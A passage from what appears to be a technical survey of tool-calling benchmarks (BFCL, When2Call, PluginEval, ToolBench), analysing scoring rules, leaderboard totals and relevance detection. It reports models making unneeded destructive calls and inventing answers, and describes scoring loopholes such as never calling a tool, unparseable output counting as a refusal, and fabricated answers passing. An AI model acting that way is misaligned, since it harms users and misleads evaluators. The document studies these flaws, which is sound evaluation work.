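| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 46.5 | 35.5 | 31.5 |

Every complication lowered every score. Three of the models scored lowest when a value was missing, while Qwen3-8B scored lowest with long contexts. The long-context scores partly reflect how much text a model can take in at once, because BFCL counted conversations that exceeded that limit as failures. Each open model had between 1 and 62 such conversations.

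The missing-function and missing-parameter categories each add a turn in which the model shouldn't call anything. The checker enforces this loosely, because calls that only read data don't change the state. A model that searches the user's files and then asks for the missing value can still pass. That seems reasonable, since searching first may make the question unnecessary.

### Extra calls and unanswered questions

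Unnecessary calls are more worrying when they change something. A model could delete a file and create it again, or switch a car's engine off and on, and still end in the right state. To find out how much such calls affect scores, Kovalenko and Redchych replayed each model's recorded calls and applied a stricter rule. A conversation passes only if it passes BFCL's check, contains no destructive calls beyond those in the reference, and doesn't repeat a write that has a further effect each time. They count a call as destructive if it affects other people or can't be undone, such as erasing a file, spending money or applying a car's brakes.

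Llama-xLAM-2-8B, the best model on BFCL's own score, dropped from 77.0% to 62.5% on the basic conversations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 dropped only from 71.5% to 69.0% and took the lead. Llama-xLAM-2-8B fell further when a function was missing, from 72.0% to 50.0%. Some models responded to a missing function by calling a different, destructive one.

The number of destructive calls a model makes depends on which functions count as destructive. Four annotators, two of them language models, disagreed about cases such as overwriting a file or removing an empty folder, and the final list includes every function that any of them considered destructive. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 201 extra destructive calls under that list, but 70 under one annotator's labels. The main result depends less on this choice, since Llama-xLAM-2-8B lost at least 14 points on the basic conversations under every version of the list.

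Not all of these calls do harm. In the renaming example, deleting the temporary backup would break the stricter rule, but the user would lose nothing. The stricter score is best read alongside BFCL's, as a measure of caution. The two scores ranked the 11 open models almost identically, so BFCL's score is a fair guide to their order, though it doesn't show how carelessly some of them act.

Extra calls also cost money, because each new step sends the conversation to the model again. In the basic conversations, steps containing only unnecessary calls accounted for up to 28% of a model's input text.

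A more cautious model can even score worse. Of the 734 basic turns, 322 include a destructive reference call, and the user doesn't give permission first in any of them. If a model asks "Shall I cancel the order?" and waits, the scripted user doesn't reply, so the turn ends without a call and fails. An earlier model that Kovalenko and Redchych had trained to ask before destructive calls lost about 1.5 points on BFCL's multi-turn tasks as a result.

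They then added a scripted user who could answer questions. Claude Haiku 5.5's average across the four categories rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, but no other model showed a clear gain. The models mostly asked for information and almost never for permission. Of the 712 conversations that needed a destructive call, no model completed more than six with permission for every such call. BFCL's silent user therefore does little to lower most current models' scores, but it gives developers a reason not to train models to ask.

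### Web search and memory

The web search and memory tasks in BFCL V4 account for 40% of the overall score. The evaluator compares the model's final answer with a short reference answer and doesn't grade the steps that led to it.

One question in *bfcl v4 web search*, a copy of the dataset, asks for the richest billionaire, according to Forbes in April 2025, from the country that produces the most expensive tea. The dataset breaks this into three steps: identify the tea (Da Hong Pao), find the country it comes from (China), and find the richest person there. The reference answer is Zhang Yiming.

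A model can reach this answer even if it picks the wrong Chinese tea, because that tea still leads to China and then to Zhang. It might also produce the name from its training data without confirming it with a search. Because the evaluator doesn't check sources, a model can give the right name and cite a page that doesn't support it.

The dataset shows how easily such facts go out of date. Its answer to the last step is Zhong Shanshan, not Zhang Yiming, probably because the entry comes from an older ranking, when Zhong was at the top of Forbes's list for China. The outdated entry doesn't affect the score, but a benchmark that graded each step would mark some correct searches wrong. Matching the final answer can also reject a correct answer because of its wording, since "Yiming Zhang" may not count as "Zhang Yiming".

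Web search also brings back the dependence on outside services. Gorilla's official package sends searches to the SerpAPI service, and EvalScope warns that the results may be all zeros if the tester runs out of credit. Testers can switch to another search service by changing one function in the code, but two models tested with different services haven't taken quite the same test. Even the same service may return different pages a month later, although the date in the tea question keeps its right answer the same.

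Two web search categories differ in whether the search results include short extracts from each page. Without extracts, the model has to open pages to see what they contain. In a sample run by EvalScope, Qwen-Plus answered seven of ten questions with extracts and four of ten without. Ten questions are too few to measure the difference, but they illustrate why the two scores need to be reported separately.

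In the memory tasks, the model first goes through a set of conversations and saves information it may need, then later has to answer questions from what it saved. BFCL tests three kinds of storage: named entries, a store that finds entries by similarity of meaning, and a running summary. In EvalScope's sample run, Qwen-Plus answered one question out of ten correctly with each of the first two and three out of ten with the running summary.

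It's hard to tell from a wrong answer alone why the model failed. If it doesn't recall a peanut allergy that the user mentioned in an earlier conversation, it may never have saved the allergy, or it may have saved it and then failed to find it. These failures need different fixes. Even when the model answers correctly, its memory could contain false statements about the user that no question tests.

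Checking the stored memory after the first stage would distinguish failures to save a fact from failures to find it later. But named entries and summaries would be hard to check because they contain free text, and "allergic to peanuts" and "can't eat peanuts" would both be good notes.

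## What does relevance detection measure?

Relevance detection tests whether a model calls a function when one fits the request and refrains when none does. BFCL scores it by checking only whether the output contains a call, a much simpler rule than AST matching.

### Two kinds of item

An irrelevance item gives the model only functions that don't fit the request. EvalScope prints an example in which the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, and the only function is `determine_body_mass_index`, which takes a person's weight and height. The model passes if it makes no call. The item is slightly tricky because the user supplies a height and another number that could be mistaken for a weight.

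A relevance item offers at least one function that fits the user's request, and the model passes if it makes any call. Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Lisbon on Friday, and the model has a function `get_forecast(city, day)`. A call for Lisbon on Friday passes, but so does a call for Lagos on Monday. Amazon's technical report *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) notes that the relevance score "does not verify function signature accuracy".

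In Meta's copy of the checker, "no function call" covers both an empty list of calls and output that the parser can't decode, according to a comment in Llama Stack's *precommit local run*, a code change that tidied up the copy. Unreadable output therefore counts as a correct refusal on an irrelevance item and as a failure on a relevance item.

The checker treats a parsing error as a sign that the model answered in words instead of calling a function. This works well for ordinary prose such as "The area is 25 square metres", which isn't a valid function call. But it also gives credit for botched calls. In prompt mode, a model might write "Let me work that out:" and then call the body mass function. Python can't parse the whole reply, so the model passes even though it chose a function that doesn't fit.

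The checker also ignores the text of a reply that contains no function call. For the triangle's area, "25 square metres", "250 square metres" and "I can't help with that" all pass. BFCL V4 reports irrelevance under the heading "Hallucination", which is misleading because a model with no weather function can make up a forecast for Lisbon and still pass.

Older results can be misread because the labels have changed. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (July 2024) uses "relevance" to mean detecting that no function fits, which BFCL now calls irrelevance.

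### Hits, false alarms and the model that never calls

Each item has two possible outcomes:

| | Model makes a call | Model makes no call |
|---|---|---|
| **A function fits** | Hit | Miss |
| **No function fits** | False alarm | Correct refusal |

Relevance accuracy is the hit rate, and irrelevance accuracy is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. BFCL V4 has 1,124 irrelevance items (240 from the original collection and 884 live ones) but only 16 relevance items. The next table shows how three policies score on these items, and its last column pools all 1,140.

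| Policy | Relevance accuracy | Irrelevance accuracy | Average of the two | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always call | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Never call | 0% | 100% | 50% | 98.6% |
| 90% hits, 20% false alarms | 90% | 80% | 85% | 80.1% |

A model that never calls a tool gets a perfect irrelevance score, whatever the requests are. A model can also raise its score by calling tools less often. If the hit rate of the model in the last row fell from 90% to 60% and its false-alarm rate from 20% to 5%, its irrelevance accuracy would rise from 80% to 95%. The average of its hit rate and irrelevance accuracy would fall from 85% to 77.5%, because the hit rate would lose 30 points and irrelevance accuracy would gain only 15.

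The average gives 50% to any model that ignores the request, including one that calls at random, so it better measures whether a model can tell the two kinds of item apart. It treats a missed call and a needless call as equally bad, although in practice a needless cancellation could do far more harm than a needless weather lookup.

*Hammer* (2024), a paper on function-calling models small enough to run on a phone, reproduces the BFCL leaderboard of September 2024. GPT-4o-mini scored 79.2% on irrelevance and 80.5% on relevance, while GPT-4-0125-Preview scored 61.4% and 97.6%. Their averages across the two measures are within half a point of each other, so GPT-4o-mini's 18-point lead on irrelevance mostly reflects less willingness to call functions. But Hammer-7b beat GPT-4-Turbo on both irrelevance (72.9% to 61.8%) and relevance (92.7% to 82.9%), which is better evidence that it could tell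 when a function fitted.

The relevance score is imprecise because it is based on only 16 items, each worth 6.25 points. A model with a true hit rate of 90% has roughly one chance in five of a perfect score, and about the same chance of scoring 81% or less. BFCL's 2,501 ordinary single-turn items, where a function always fits, would give a much more precise hit rate. The evaluator would only need to count how often the model made any call, right or wrong.

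Some models score as the never-call policy would. *ToLeaP* (2025), a study of how models learn to use tools, lists three small models, including Gemma-2-2b-it, with 100% on both irrelevance categories and 0% on relevance and every category that requires a call. A model could get these scores either by always declining or by writing calls the parser can't read. The fourth small model in that group, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, scored only 8.3% and 33.8% on the irrelevance categories but was the only one to produce usable calls, passing 53% of the simple items.

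BFCL's developers noticed the problem in 2024. HuanzhiMao, in *[BFCL] How should we calculate the overall accuracy for V2-Live dataset?*, pointed out that weak models whose output couldn't be decoded into a function call scored almost 100% on irrelevance. The overall score for the live items was then an average weighted by item count, and HuanzhiMao estimated that these models could get at least half of it. But the post lists 875 irrelevance items out of 2,251, so the share was closer to 39%, which is still substantial.

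V4 makes irrelevance a separate tenth of the overall score, which limits how much a model can gain by never calling a tool. The 16 relevance items don't count towards the overall score, but the other categories still penalise such a model. It gets full marks for irrelevance, worth 10 points out of 100, but nothing for the single-turn calls or the multi-turn conversations. It could gain a few more points in the web search and memory tasks, where the evaluator checks only the final answer, if it happened to know or guess some answers.

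### Different reasons not to call

A model may have several reasons to refrain, and each needs a different reply. Suppose the only function is again `get_forecast(city, day)`:

| Situation | The user asks | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| No tool is needed | "How many days are there in a week?" | Answer directly |
| No suitable tool exists | "When is high tide in Lisbon on Friday?" | Say that it can't look this up |
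| A tool fits, but information is missing | "Will it rain on Friday?" | Ask which city |
| A tool fits, and the request is complete | "Will it rain in Lisbon on Friday?" | Call the function |

For the first three, a rule that checks only whether the model made a call gives the same result whatever the model writes in its reply. BFCL's multi-turn tasks distinguish missing functions from missing values, but they don't grade the model's reply either.

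BFCL also tests whether a function fits the question, not whether the model needs it. When only the body mass function is available for the triangle question, a model that replies "25 square metres" passes. If the benchmark replaced that function with one for triangle areas, the question would become an ordinary call item and the same correct reply would fail. A developer may well want the call, since a calculator is more reliable than the model's own arithmetic, but that depends on the model and on how hard the calculation is.

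Relevance detection scores also depend on how closely the unsuitable function resembles the request. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) examined the errors of three fine-tuned models on BFCL's 240 original irrelevance items. The models made 17, 11 and 6 errors, and in every case the function overlapped with the request in its name or parameters. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when asked to "find out about traffic laws in Texas". The ranking of these models therefore depends mostly on a small group of items in which the function resembles the request.

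### What the model does instead

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) tested what models do when they shouldn't call a tool. They started with questions from BFCL's live collection that need a tool, such as requests for current information or a database record. They then used a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, to write up to two new questions from each original. One leaves out a value that the function requires, so the model being tested should ask for it. The other asks for something on the same subject that the function can't do, so the model should say it is unable to help.

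The resulting 3,652 items each have four possible responses: call the function, ask for information, say that the model can't answer, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong here, because the model would have to make it up. For open models, the evaluator picks the prepared response to which the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length. This gives repeatable results, but it measures only how the model ranks four texts, and the model might respond differently when writing its own reply.

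These percentages come from the paper's counts of each model's choices. The last two columns cover the same items, where no available function can answer the question.

| Model | Calls when it should | Asks when a value is missing | Makes no call when no function fits | Says it can't answer when no function fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 4% | 20% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 64% | 63% | 4% |
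| xLAM 7B | 58% | 60% | 76% | 13% |

A rule like BFCL's would pass xLAM 7B, a model trained for function calling, on 76% of the 1,295 items where no function fits, but the model chose the right response on only 13%. On most of the others it asked the user for more information, which no function could have used, and on 249 it made up an answer. Llama, by contrast, called the function in 95% of the cases where it should have asked for a missing value, presumably inventing the value.

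Among the commercial models, irrelevance scores were a poor guide to performance on When2Call. GPT-4o scored 83.8% on BFCL's irrelevance items and GPT-4-Turbo 35.6%, but on When2Call GPT-4-Turbo was slightly ahead, with 64.3% against 61.3%. Ross and colleagues tested these models on a sample of 300 items and used GPT-4-Turbo itself to sort the free-form replies into the four types, so the three-point lead means little. The two models were still much closer on When2Call than their 48-point gap on irrelevance would suggest.

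Training a model to hold back can also make it less likely to call a tool when it should. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of good and bad responses, and the share of unanswerable questions on which it responded that it couldn't help rose from 17% to 66%. The share of suitable requests on which it chose the call fell from 97% to 77%. Its BFCL accuracy on actual calls barely changed, from 62.2% to 62.5%, so the drop may be partly an effect of the multiple-choice format.

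The test data have flaws too. The researchers checked 50 supposedly unanswerable questions by hand and found problems in nine. Some were vague, and three could be partly answered without a tool. They found no problems in 50 questions with a missing value. These flaws can't explain why scores for admitting inability are so low, but they make small differences between models on the unanswerable questions less reliable.

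### Harder refusals

*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) divides the decision to call a tool into three steps. The model first judges whether the request needs a tool. If it does, the model judges whether a particular plugin (a tool or small group of tools) offers what the user wants, and if so, whether the user has given enough information for a valid call. A mistake at one step can't be corrected at the next.

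Their benchmark has 3,000 requests in Chinese, covering 54 plugins. In 2,500 of them the model should call one or more tools, and in the other 500 it should call none. These 500 are deliberately difficult. To grade their difficulty, the researchers ran a reference model on each request several times and classed it as hard only if the model got it wrong every time.

The proportions are almost the reverse of those in BFCL's relevance test, so a model that never calls a tool would have an accuracy of only about 17%. Xu and colleagues also report missed calls and spurious calls separately. The last column gives the rate of spurious calls on a set with more easy items.

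| Model | Missed calls | Spurious calls | Spurious calls, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0% | 29.1% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 18.6% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.3% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 24.3% | 24.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.7% | 33.2% | 4.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 missed the fewest calls but made many that it shouldn't have, which may just reflect a greater tendency to call tools. GPT-5.4 missed the most calls and also made the most spurious ones. A lower tendency to call tools could explain the missed calls, but it should also have reduced the spurious ones.

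GPT-5.4 made the most spurious calls of any model on the harder set and the fewest on the easier one. The stated change in difficulty can't fully explain this. The share of hard items fell from 20% to 10% and the share of medium items from 40% to 30%, so if the model's error rate at each level had stayed the same, its spurious calls could at most have halved, but they fell to an eighth. The easier set probably also contains different requests, or its negative requests don't follow the stated proportions. Either way, a model's rate of spurious calls depends heavily on which requests the test includes, so the 33% rate doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.4 makes needless calls in everyday use.

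The evaluator's verdicts look sound. Three human reviewers checked 50 missed calls and 50 spurious calls and agreed with the evaluator on all of them. They confirmed 88% to 93% of the errors in parameter values, where an LLM judge decides whether two values mean the same thing. But the results combine every reason for not calling a tool into a single spurious-call rate, so they don't show whether GPT-5.4 struggled more with requests that needed no tool or with requests that needed a different one.

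### Whether a call was worth making

A model may not need a tool even when the tool fits and the request is complete. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tests for this with a benchmark of 2,700 test tasks. Models can mostly solve the easy tasks alone, so these tasks reveal unnecessary calls. The hard tasks are almost impossible without a tool, and most models solve the medium ones without a tool only some of the time. The researchers confirmed these difficulty levels by having models answer every task without tools.

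Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured need and benefit separately for each model and question. They ran every question without the tool, with the model forced to use it, and with the model free to choose. A model needs the tool if its answer without it isn't good enough, and benefits if its answer with the tool scores higher. A model can need the tool without benefiting from it, because a search can return nothing useful.

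The study covered seven models and six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. In one search task, models described 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs, and an LLM judge scored the accuracy of their claims from 0 to 1. The numbers in brackets are how often the model searched.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model chooses | Best choice in hindsight |
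|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

When the models could choose whether to search, Mistral never did and Llama always did. GPT-5.5 searched about a third of the time and gained nothing overall, although searching on the right 39% of questions would have raised its score to 0.94. That score is an upper limit because it is calculated by taking the better of two results for each question after seeing both, which also counts differences due to luck. Such differences are more likely because GPT-5.5 ran with random variation switched on.

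Searching sometimes made answers worse. When GPT-OSS-120B scored high without the tool, a forced search moved the answer to a lower score band in 32% of cases. When it scored low or in the middle band, the search moved the answer to a higher band in 44% of cases. Wu and colleagues describe searching as often redundant because 58% of all answers stayed in the same band. However, the middle band runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so an answer could improve from 0.2 to 0.8 without counting as a change.

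In a more extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B used a calculator 97% of the time on a set of word problems with large numbers and solved 2% of them. When the researchers allowed only its earliest calls, capped at 20% of the problems, it solved 14%. The calculator suited the task, and the model often needed help with the arithmetic, but the model couldn't use the tool properly. Relevance detection would have counted nearly all of the original calls as hits.

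Wu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether it needed the tool. Letting the classifier decide raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on the search task from 0.72 to 0.76, and Mistral's from 0.70 to 0.79. On the word problems, it lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43. Besides need, the benefit of a call depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

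## What goes into a BFCL overall score?

The overall score in BFCL V4 is a weighted average of five parts. The agentic tasks (web search and memory) count for 40%, multi-turn conversations for 30%, and live single calls, non-live single calls and irrelevance for 10% each. Experts wrote the non-live items for the benchmark, and users contributed the live ones. The 16 relevance items and V4's tests of prompt format don't count toward the score.

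### A worked total

Web search and memory each account for half of the agentic category's weight in the overall score. GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranked fourth on the official leaderboard of 12 April 2026. LLM Reference's *BFCL* (2026), a page that tracks scores on the benchmark, copies its results from that leaderboard.

| Part | Weight | Items | GLM-4.6 (%) | Points towards the total |
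|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20% | 200 | 77.50 | 15.500 |
| Memory | 20% | 465 | 55.70 | 11.140 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 800 | 68.00 | 20.400 |
| Live | 10% | 1,351 | 80.90 | 8.090 |
| Non-live | 10% | 1,150 | 87.56 | 8.756 |
| Irrelevance | 10% | 1,124 | 84.96 | 8.496 |
| **Total** | 100% | 5,090 | | **72.382** |

The result matches the board's 72.38, so the copied figures are probably right.

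A part's weight in the overall score has little to do with how many items it contains. One web search question is worth 0.1 points of the total, about twelve times as much as an average single-call item. The multi-turn part runs the same 200 conversations in four forms, and the memory part appears to ask the same 155 questions with three kinds of storage. Together, these two parts make up half of the total and contain about 355 distinct tasks.

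With so few tasks, scores depend partly on which questions happened to be chosen. GLM-4.6's total would have a standard error of about 0.9 points even if all the items were independent, and the repeated tasks probably make it larger. The third-place entry, at 72.5, is effectively tied with GLM-4.6.

### How each part is averaged

EvalScope's sample run of Qwen-Plus, with ten items per category, shows most of the averaging rules. The model scored 70% and 40% in the two web search categories and 10%, 30% and 10% in the three memory categories. Its reported agentic score, 35.84%, is the midpoint between the web search average (55%) and the memory average (16.67%). A plain average of all five categories would be 32%. Each web search category therefore carries 10% of the overall score and each memory category 6.7%.

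The non-live score has a similar extra step, which first averages the results for simple calls in three languages. Qwen-Plus scored 100% on Python, 50% on Java and 60% on JavaScript, for an average of 70%. That average counts equally with the scores for multiple, parallel and parallel-multiple calls, which were each 90%, so the non-live score is 85%. Simple Python calls, the most basic test in the benchmark, make up less than 1% of the overall score. The multi-turn score is a plain average of its four categories.

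The sample doesn't reveal whether the live score is a plain or a weighted average, because each category has ten items and both methods give the same result. In the full collection, EvalScope counts 1,053 items in the "multiple" category and 16 in "parallel", so under a plain average one parallel item would count as much as about 66 multiple items. HuanzhiMao's 2024 post describes an average weighted by the number of items.

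The live score that Sassella and colleagues report from running BFCL V3 through EvalScope appears to be weighted by item, although they label it an unweighted average. In their results, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, scored zero on all parallel and parallel-multiple tasks because of a problem with its response format. With two of the four live categories at zero, an unweighted average couldn't exceed 50%, yet the model's live score was 73.6%. Weighting by item would explain this, since those two categories hold only 40 of the 1,351 live items, or 3%. On the non-live part, where each category counts equally, the same two categories make up half of the score, and the model got just 33.8%.

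### Equal totals, different models

OpenAI's GPT-5-nano ranked 24th on the April board, and Nanbeige4-3B-Thinking, a small open model, ranked 25th. The last column shows how many points of the total each difference accounts for.

| Part | GPT-5-nano | Nanbeige4-3B | Lead in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 72.50 | 21.50 | GPT-5-nano by 10.2 |
| Memory | 24.73 | 36.77 | Nanbeige by 2.4 |
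| Multi-turn | 34.50 | 51.12 | Nanbeige by 5.0 |
| Live | 59.44 | 79.42 | Nanbeige by 2.0 |
| Non-live | 68.00 | 81.58 | Nanbeige by 1.4 |
| Irrelevance | 89.10 | 83.09 | GPT-5-nano by 0.6 |
| **Total** | **51.45** | **51.40** | GPT-5-nano by less than 0.1 |

Nanbeige scored 20 points higher on live calls and almost 14 points higher on non-live ones. Together these add only 3.4 points to its total, because single calls count for a fifth of the score. GPT-5-nano offsets most of Nanbeige's advantages with its web search score and the rest with a small lead on irrelevance. Although the totals don't show it, Nanbeige looks like a much better choice for an application that makes single calls to a company's own functions.

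A high single-call score doesn't guarantee a good total either. *Agent-Reflex* (2026), a paper on training agents, points out that a model can score near the maximum on non-live items and still fail the multi-turn categories. EngGPT2 came close to this pattern in the tests by Sassella and colleagues, scoring 73.8% on non-live items and 1.0% on multi-turn conversations.

The total can also hide a trade-off made in training. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model gained 4.7 points on multi-turn tasks and matched its base model on live calls, but lost 3.3 points on non-live calls. Its irrelevance scores also fell, by 13.8 points on the original items and 6.7 on the live ones, which means it became more likely to call a function that doesn't fit the request. Under V4's weights, the multi-turn gain would roughly cancel these losses, so the total would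 barely change.

### Why totals from V1 to V4 don't compare

Each new version of BFCL added tasks, and the benchmark eventually dropped its executable items, so the same model's overall score can differ greatly between versions.

In EvalScope's two sample runs, Qwen-Plus scored 70.28% overall on V3 and 52.09% on V4. Its live score was 85% both times, and its multi-turn score barely moved, from 38.33% to 37.5%. Nearly all of the 18-point drop came from V4's new tasks and new formula. V3's total was a plain average of the non-live, live and multi-turn scores, with irrelevance items counted in the first two. Multi-turn conversations therefore made up a third of the total, and single-turn items made up the rest.

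Sassella and colleagues used a formula between the two versions, averaging non-live, live, multi-turn and irrelevance scores equally and leaving out web search and memory. On the April board, their formula would give Nanbeige 73.8% and GPT-5-nano 62.8%, an 11-point gap between two models that score the same under V4. In their own results, Minerva-7B, an Italian model, scored zero on all three parts that require calls but still got a total of 25.0%. The same results would earn 10 points under V4.

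Even categories that kept their names have changed. HuanzhiMao's post lists 875 irrelevance and 41 relevance items in the live collection, whereas V4 has 884 and 16. The collection's total is still 2,251, so the maintainers seem to have reclassified or replaced some items.

Trackers and papers add to the confusion. LLM Reference's table for V3 includes two V4 scores, 72.9 and 72.2, in third and fourth place. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) reports results on "BFCL v4" that come from 309 sampled single-turn items and its own scorer. Its test covers only the parts that make up 20% of the official total, though that may be enough for the paper's purposes. A plain average of the six category scores also differs from the official total. It would be 75.8% for GLM-4.6 and 58.9% for Nanbeige, which is more than seven points above Nanbeige's official total.

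### Settings that move a score

**Calling mode.** Sassella and colleagues ran GPT-5 nano in both modes, and its total under their formula was 64.4% in native mode and 46.6% in prompt mode. Most of the difference came from multi-turn conversations (37.0% native, 0.8% prompt) and irrelevance (88.5% native, 45.4% prompt). Prompt mode did better on non-live calls, with 76.7% against 65.4%. For other models that supported both modes, the researchers reported only the better result, which is reasonable but favours those models over ones that support only one mode.

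The reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 69.57% on the April board, and the non-reasoning version scored 58.29%.

The prompt also affects the score. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, added one line to GPT-5.4's input telling it to act directly and not ask questions. Its scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points on the missing-function and missing-parameter categories and on the matching basic conversations. A rise of 13.5 points in three of the four multi-turn categories would add about three points to the V4 total.

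The extra line didn't measurably improve the model's judgment. Liu and Han compared pairs of turns in which the user made the same request, once with everything the model needed and once with a value or function missing. GPT-5.4's accuracy in deciding whether to take the requested action changed by only 1.1 points, well within the margin of error. Its score rose because BFCL doesn't score the turn on which the model should ask for what is missing, so a question gains no credit and a guess loses none unless it causes problems later. The opposite instruction made Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, 4.5 points better at this decision but lowered its official score in three of the four categories.

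A model's BFCL score can depend on the software used to run the test. EvalScope's instructions call for the October 2025 version of BFCL's package, although Gorilla released a newer one in March 2026. The adapter, which passes requests to the model, can matter far more than the package version. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Wang (2026) in which changing only the adapter raised one model's V4 result from 0.00 to 0.96. That result presumably covers only part of the benchmark, since the highest total on the tracker is 77.5%.

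In the web search tests, changing the search provider can change what the model finds. If searches fail because the tester has run out of search credit, GLM-4.6's overall score would drop by 15.5 points, to 56.9%.

**Partial runs.** Gorilla's official package marks a category that wasn't run as "N/A" but counts it as zero in the summary scores. If web search and memory weren't run, GLM-4.6's total would be 45.7%. *Small agents should know what their tools do* gives no V4 total because those two groups weren't run. The package's `--partial-eval` option, which allows testing only some items within a category, skips missing items without warning and calculates accuracy on the rest, so a run that left out the hard items would score too high.

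### Who runs the tests

Anyone can propose a model for the official board by writing and submitting the code that connects it to BFCL. LLM Reference credits the Berkeley team with running the tests for the entries it copied in detail, including GLM-4.6 and GPT-5-nano.

Careful testers can get different scores for the same model. Sassella and colleagues tested GPT-5 nano through Microsoft's Azure service, using native mode as the official Berkeley entry did. Their non-live, multi-turn and irrelevance scores were within three points of the official ones, but their live score was 66.8%, against 59.44% on the leaderboard. With 1,351 live items, a seven-point gap is too large to be due to chance alone. The service, the package version or the model's settings could each have contributed.

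Developers' own tests vary more openly. Besides its main table, LLM Reference lists seven V4 scores that it recorded in October and November 2026, all reported by the models' developers. InclusionAI ran LLaDA2.2-flash inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reported 60.8%. Sarvam reported 62.4% for its 105-billion-parameter model after excluding three live items, too few to matter. Aleph Alpha tested Kolibri-1 with its own evaluation software and published 61.4% for a compressed version of the model and 60.4% for the fuller one. A difference of a few points between two such scores could easily come from the settings. This doesn't mean that the scores are inflated, and a developer may know best how to run its own model.

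### The leaderboard in late 2026

The tracker LLM Reference checked the official board on 26 October 2026 and found it unchanged since 12 April. The tracker's own table lists 56 models, with scores from 7.2% to 77.5%. The top three scored 77.5%, 73.2% and 72.5%, though the tracker doesn't record how they were run. GLM-4.6 was fourth and Grok 4.1 Fast was fifth.

The leaderboard includes little information about the newest models. Among the detailed entries in the tracker's top 25, the latest date in a model's name is December 2025, for GPT-5.2. It ranked 16th with 55.87%, while OpenAI's older o3 ranked eighth with 63.05%. GPT-5.2 scored 25 points higher on web search, but its multi-turn score was 28.12% against o3's 62.25%, which lowered its overall score by about ten points relative to o3's. The two entries also used different calling modes, native for GPT-5.2 and prompt for o3, so the gap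 may not be entirely due to the models.

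## What do pass rate, win rate and their "solvable" versions measure?

ToolBench has no reference answers, so an LLM judge determines both its pass rate (the share of tasks passed) and its win rate (the share of comparisons won against a baseline agent). StableToolBench calculates both scores only on tasks that a panel of models classified as solvable beforehand, and calls them the solvable pass rate (SoPR) and the solvable win rate (SoWR).

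In one example that Qin and colleagues used when generating ToolBench's tasks, a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and hold a party, and asks for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in downtown Houston. Many hotels would meet the request, and the news changes every day.

### How ToolBench counts a pass

ToolBench's judge, a version of GPT-3.5, decides whether the available tools could solve the task and whether the agent's answer does solve it. Either verdict can also be "unsure". The published accounts differ on how these verdicts combine:

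| Task | What the agent does | Rules of Qin and colleagues | Description by Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Solves it | Pass | Pass |
| Solvable | Fails after trying every API and getting nothing useful | Pass | Fail |
| Solvable | Fails although the APIs returned useful data | Fail | Fail |
| Solvable | Gives an answer the judge is unsure about | Unsure | Random |
| Unsolvable | Declines | Pass | Pass |
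| Unsolvable | Invents an answer | Fail | Pass |

In the second account, a task whose solvability is unclear passes if the answer solves it, and otherwise the result is random.

Two other papers agree with Guo and colleagues that every unsolvable task counts as a pass. In *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), a failed run still passes if the judge then finds the task unsolvable. The formula in *EcoAct* (2024), a paper on cheaper agents, works the same way:

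pass rate = (unsolvable + solved) / (unsolvable + solved + unsolved)

An agent that admits it can't complete an unsolvable task has done the right thing and should get some credit. BFCL's irrelevance items reward the same behaviour. But if every unsolvable task counts as a pass, an agent gets the same credit for making up a hotel as for admitting that it couldn't find one.

Under the stricter rules, an agent can pass a solvable task by trying every API and failing, so broken APIs can produce passes. These rules also favour an agent that searches, since it will usually have tried more APIs before giving up.

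### Where the passes came from

In February 2024, Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 six times on the same 200 single-tool tasks, three times as a straight run (CoT) and three times with depth-first search (DFS), and scored the results with ToolBench's evaluator.

| Run | Tasks judged unsolvable | Answers judged solved | Pass rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT 1 | 23 | 19 | 33.0% | 50.0% |
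| CoT 2 | 29 | 16 | 31.5% | 46.5% |
| CoT 3 | 40 | 20 | 37.5% | 53.0% |
| DFS 1 | 68 | 17 | 50.5% | 54.0% |
| DFS 2 | 59 | 20 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| DFS 3 | 54 | 22 | 55.0% | 56.0% |

The first DFS run passed 101 of the 200 tasks, a pass rate of 50.5%. The judge called 68 tasks unsolvable, and under the rule that Guo and colleagues describe, those tasks alone contributed 34 percentage points. The judge found that only 17 answers solved their task, and these contributed at most 8.5 points.

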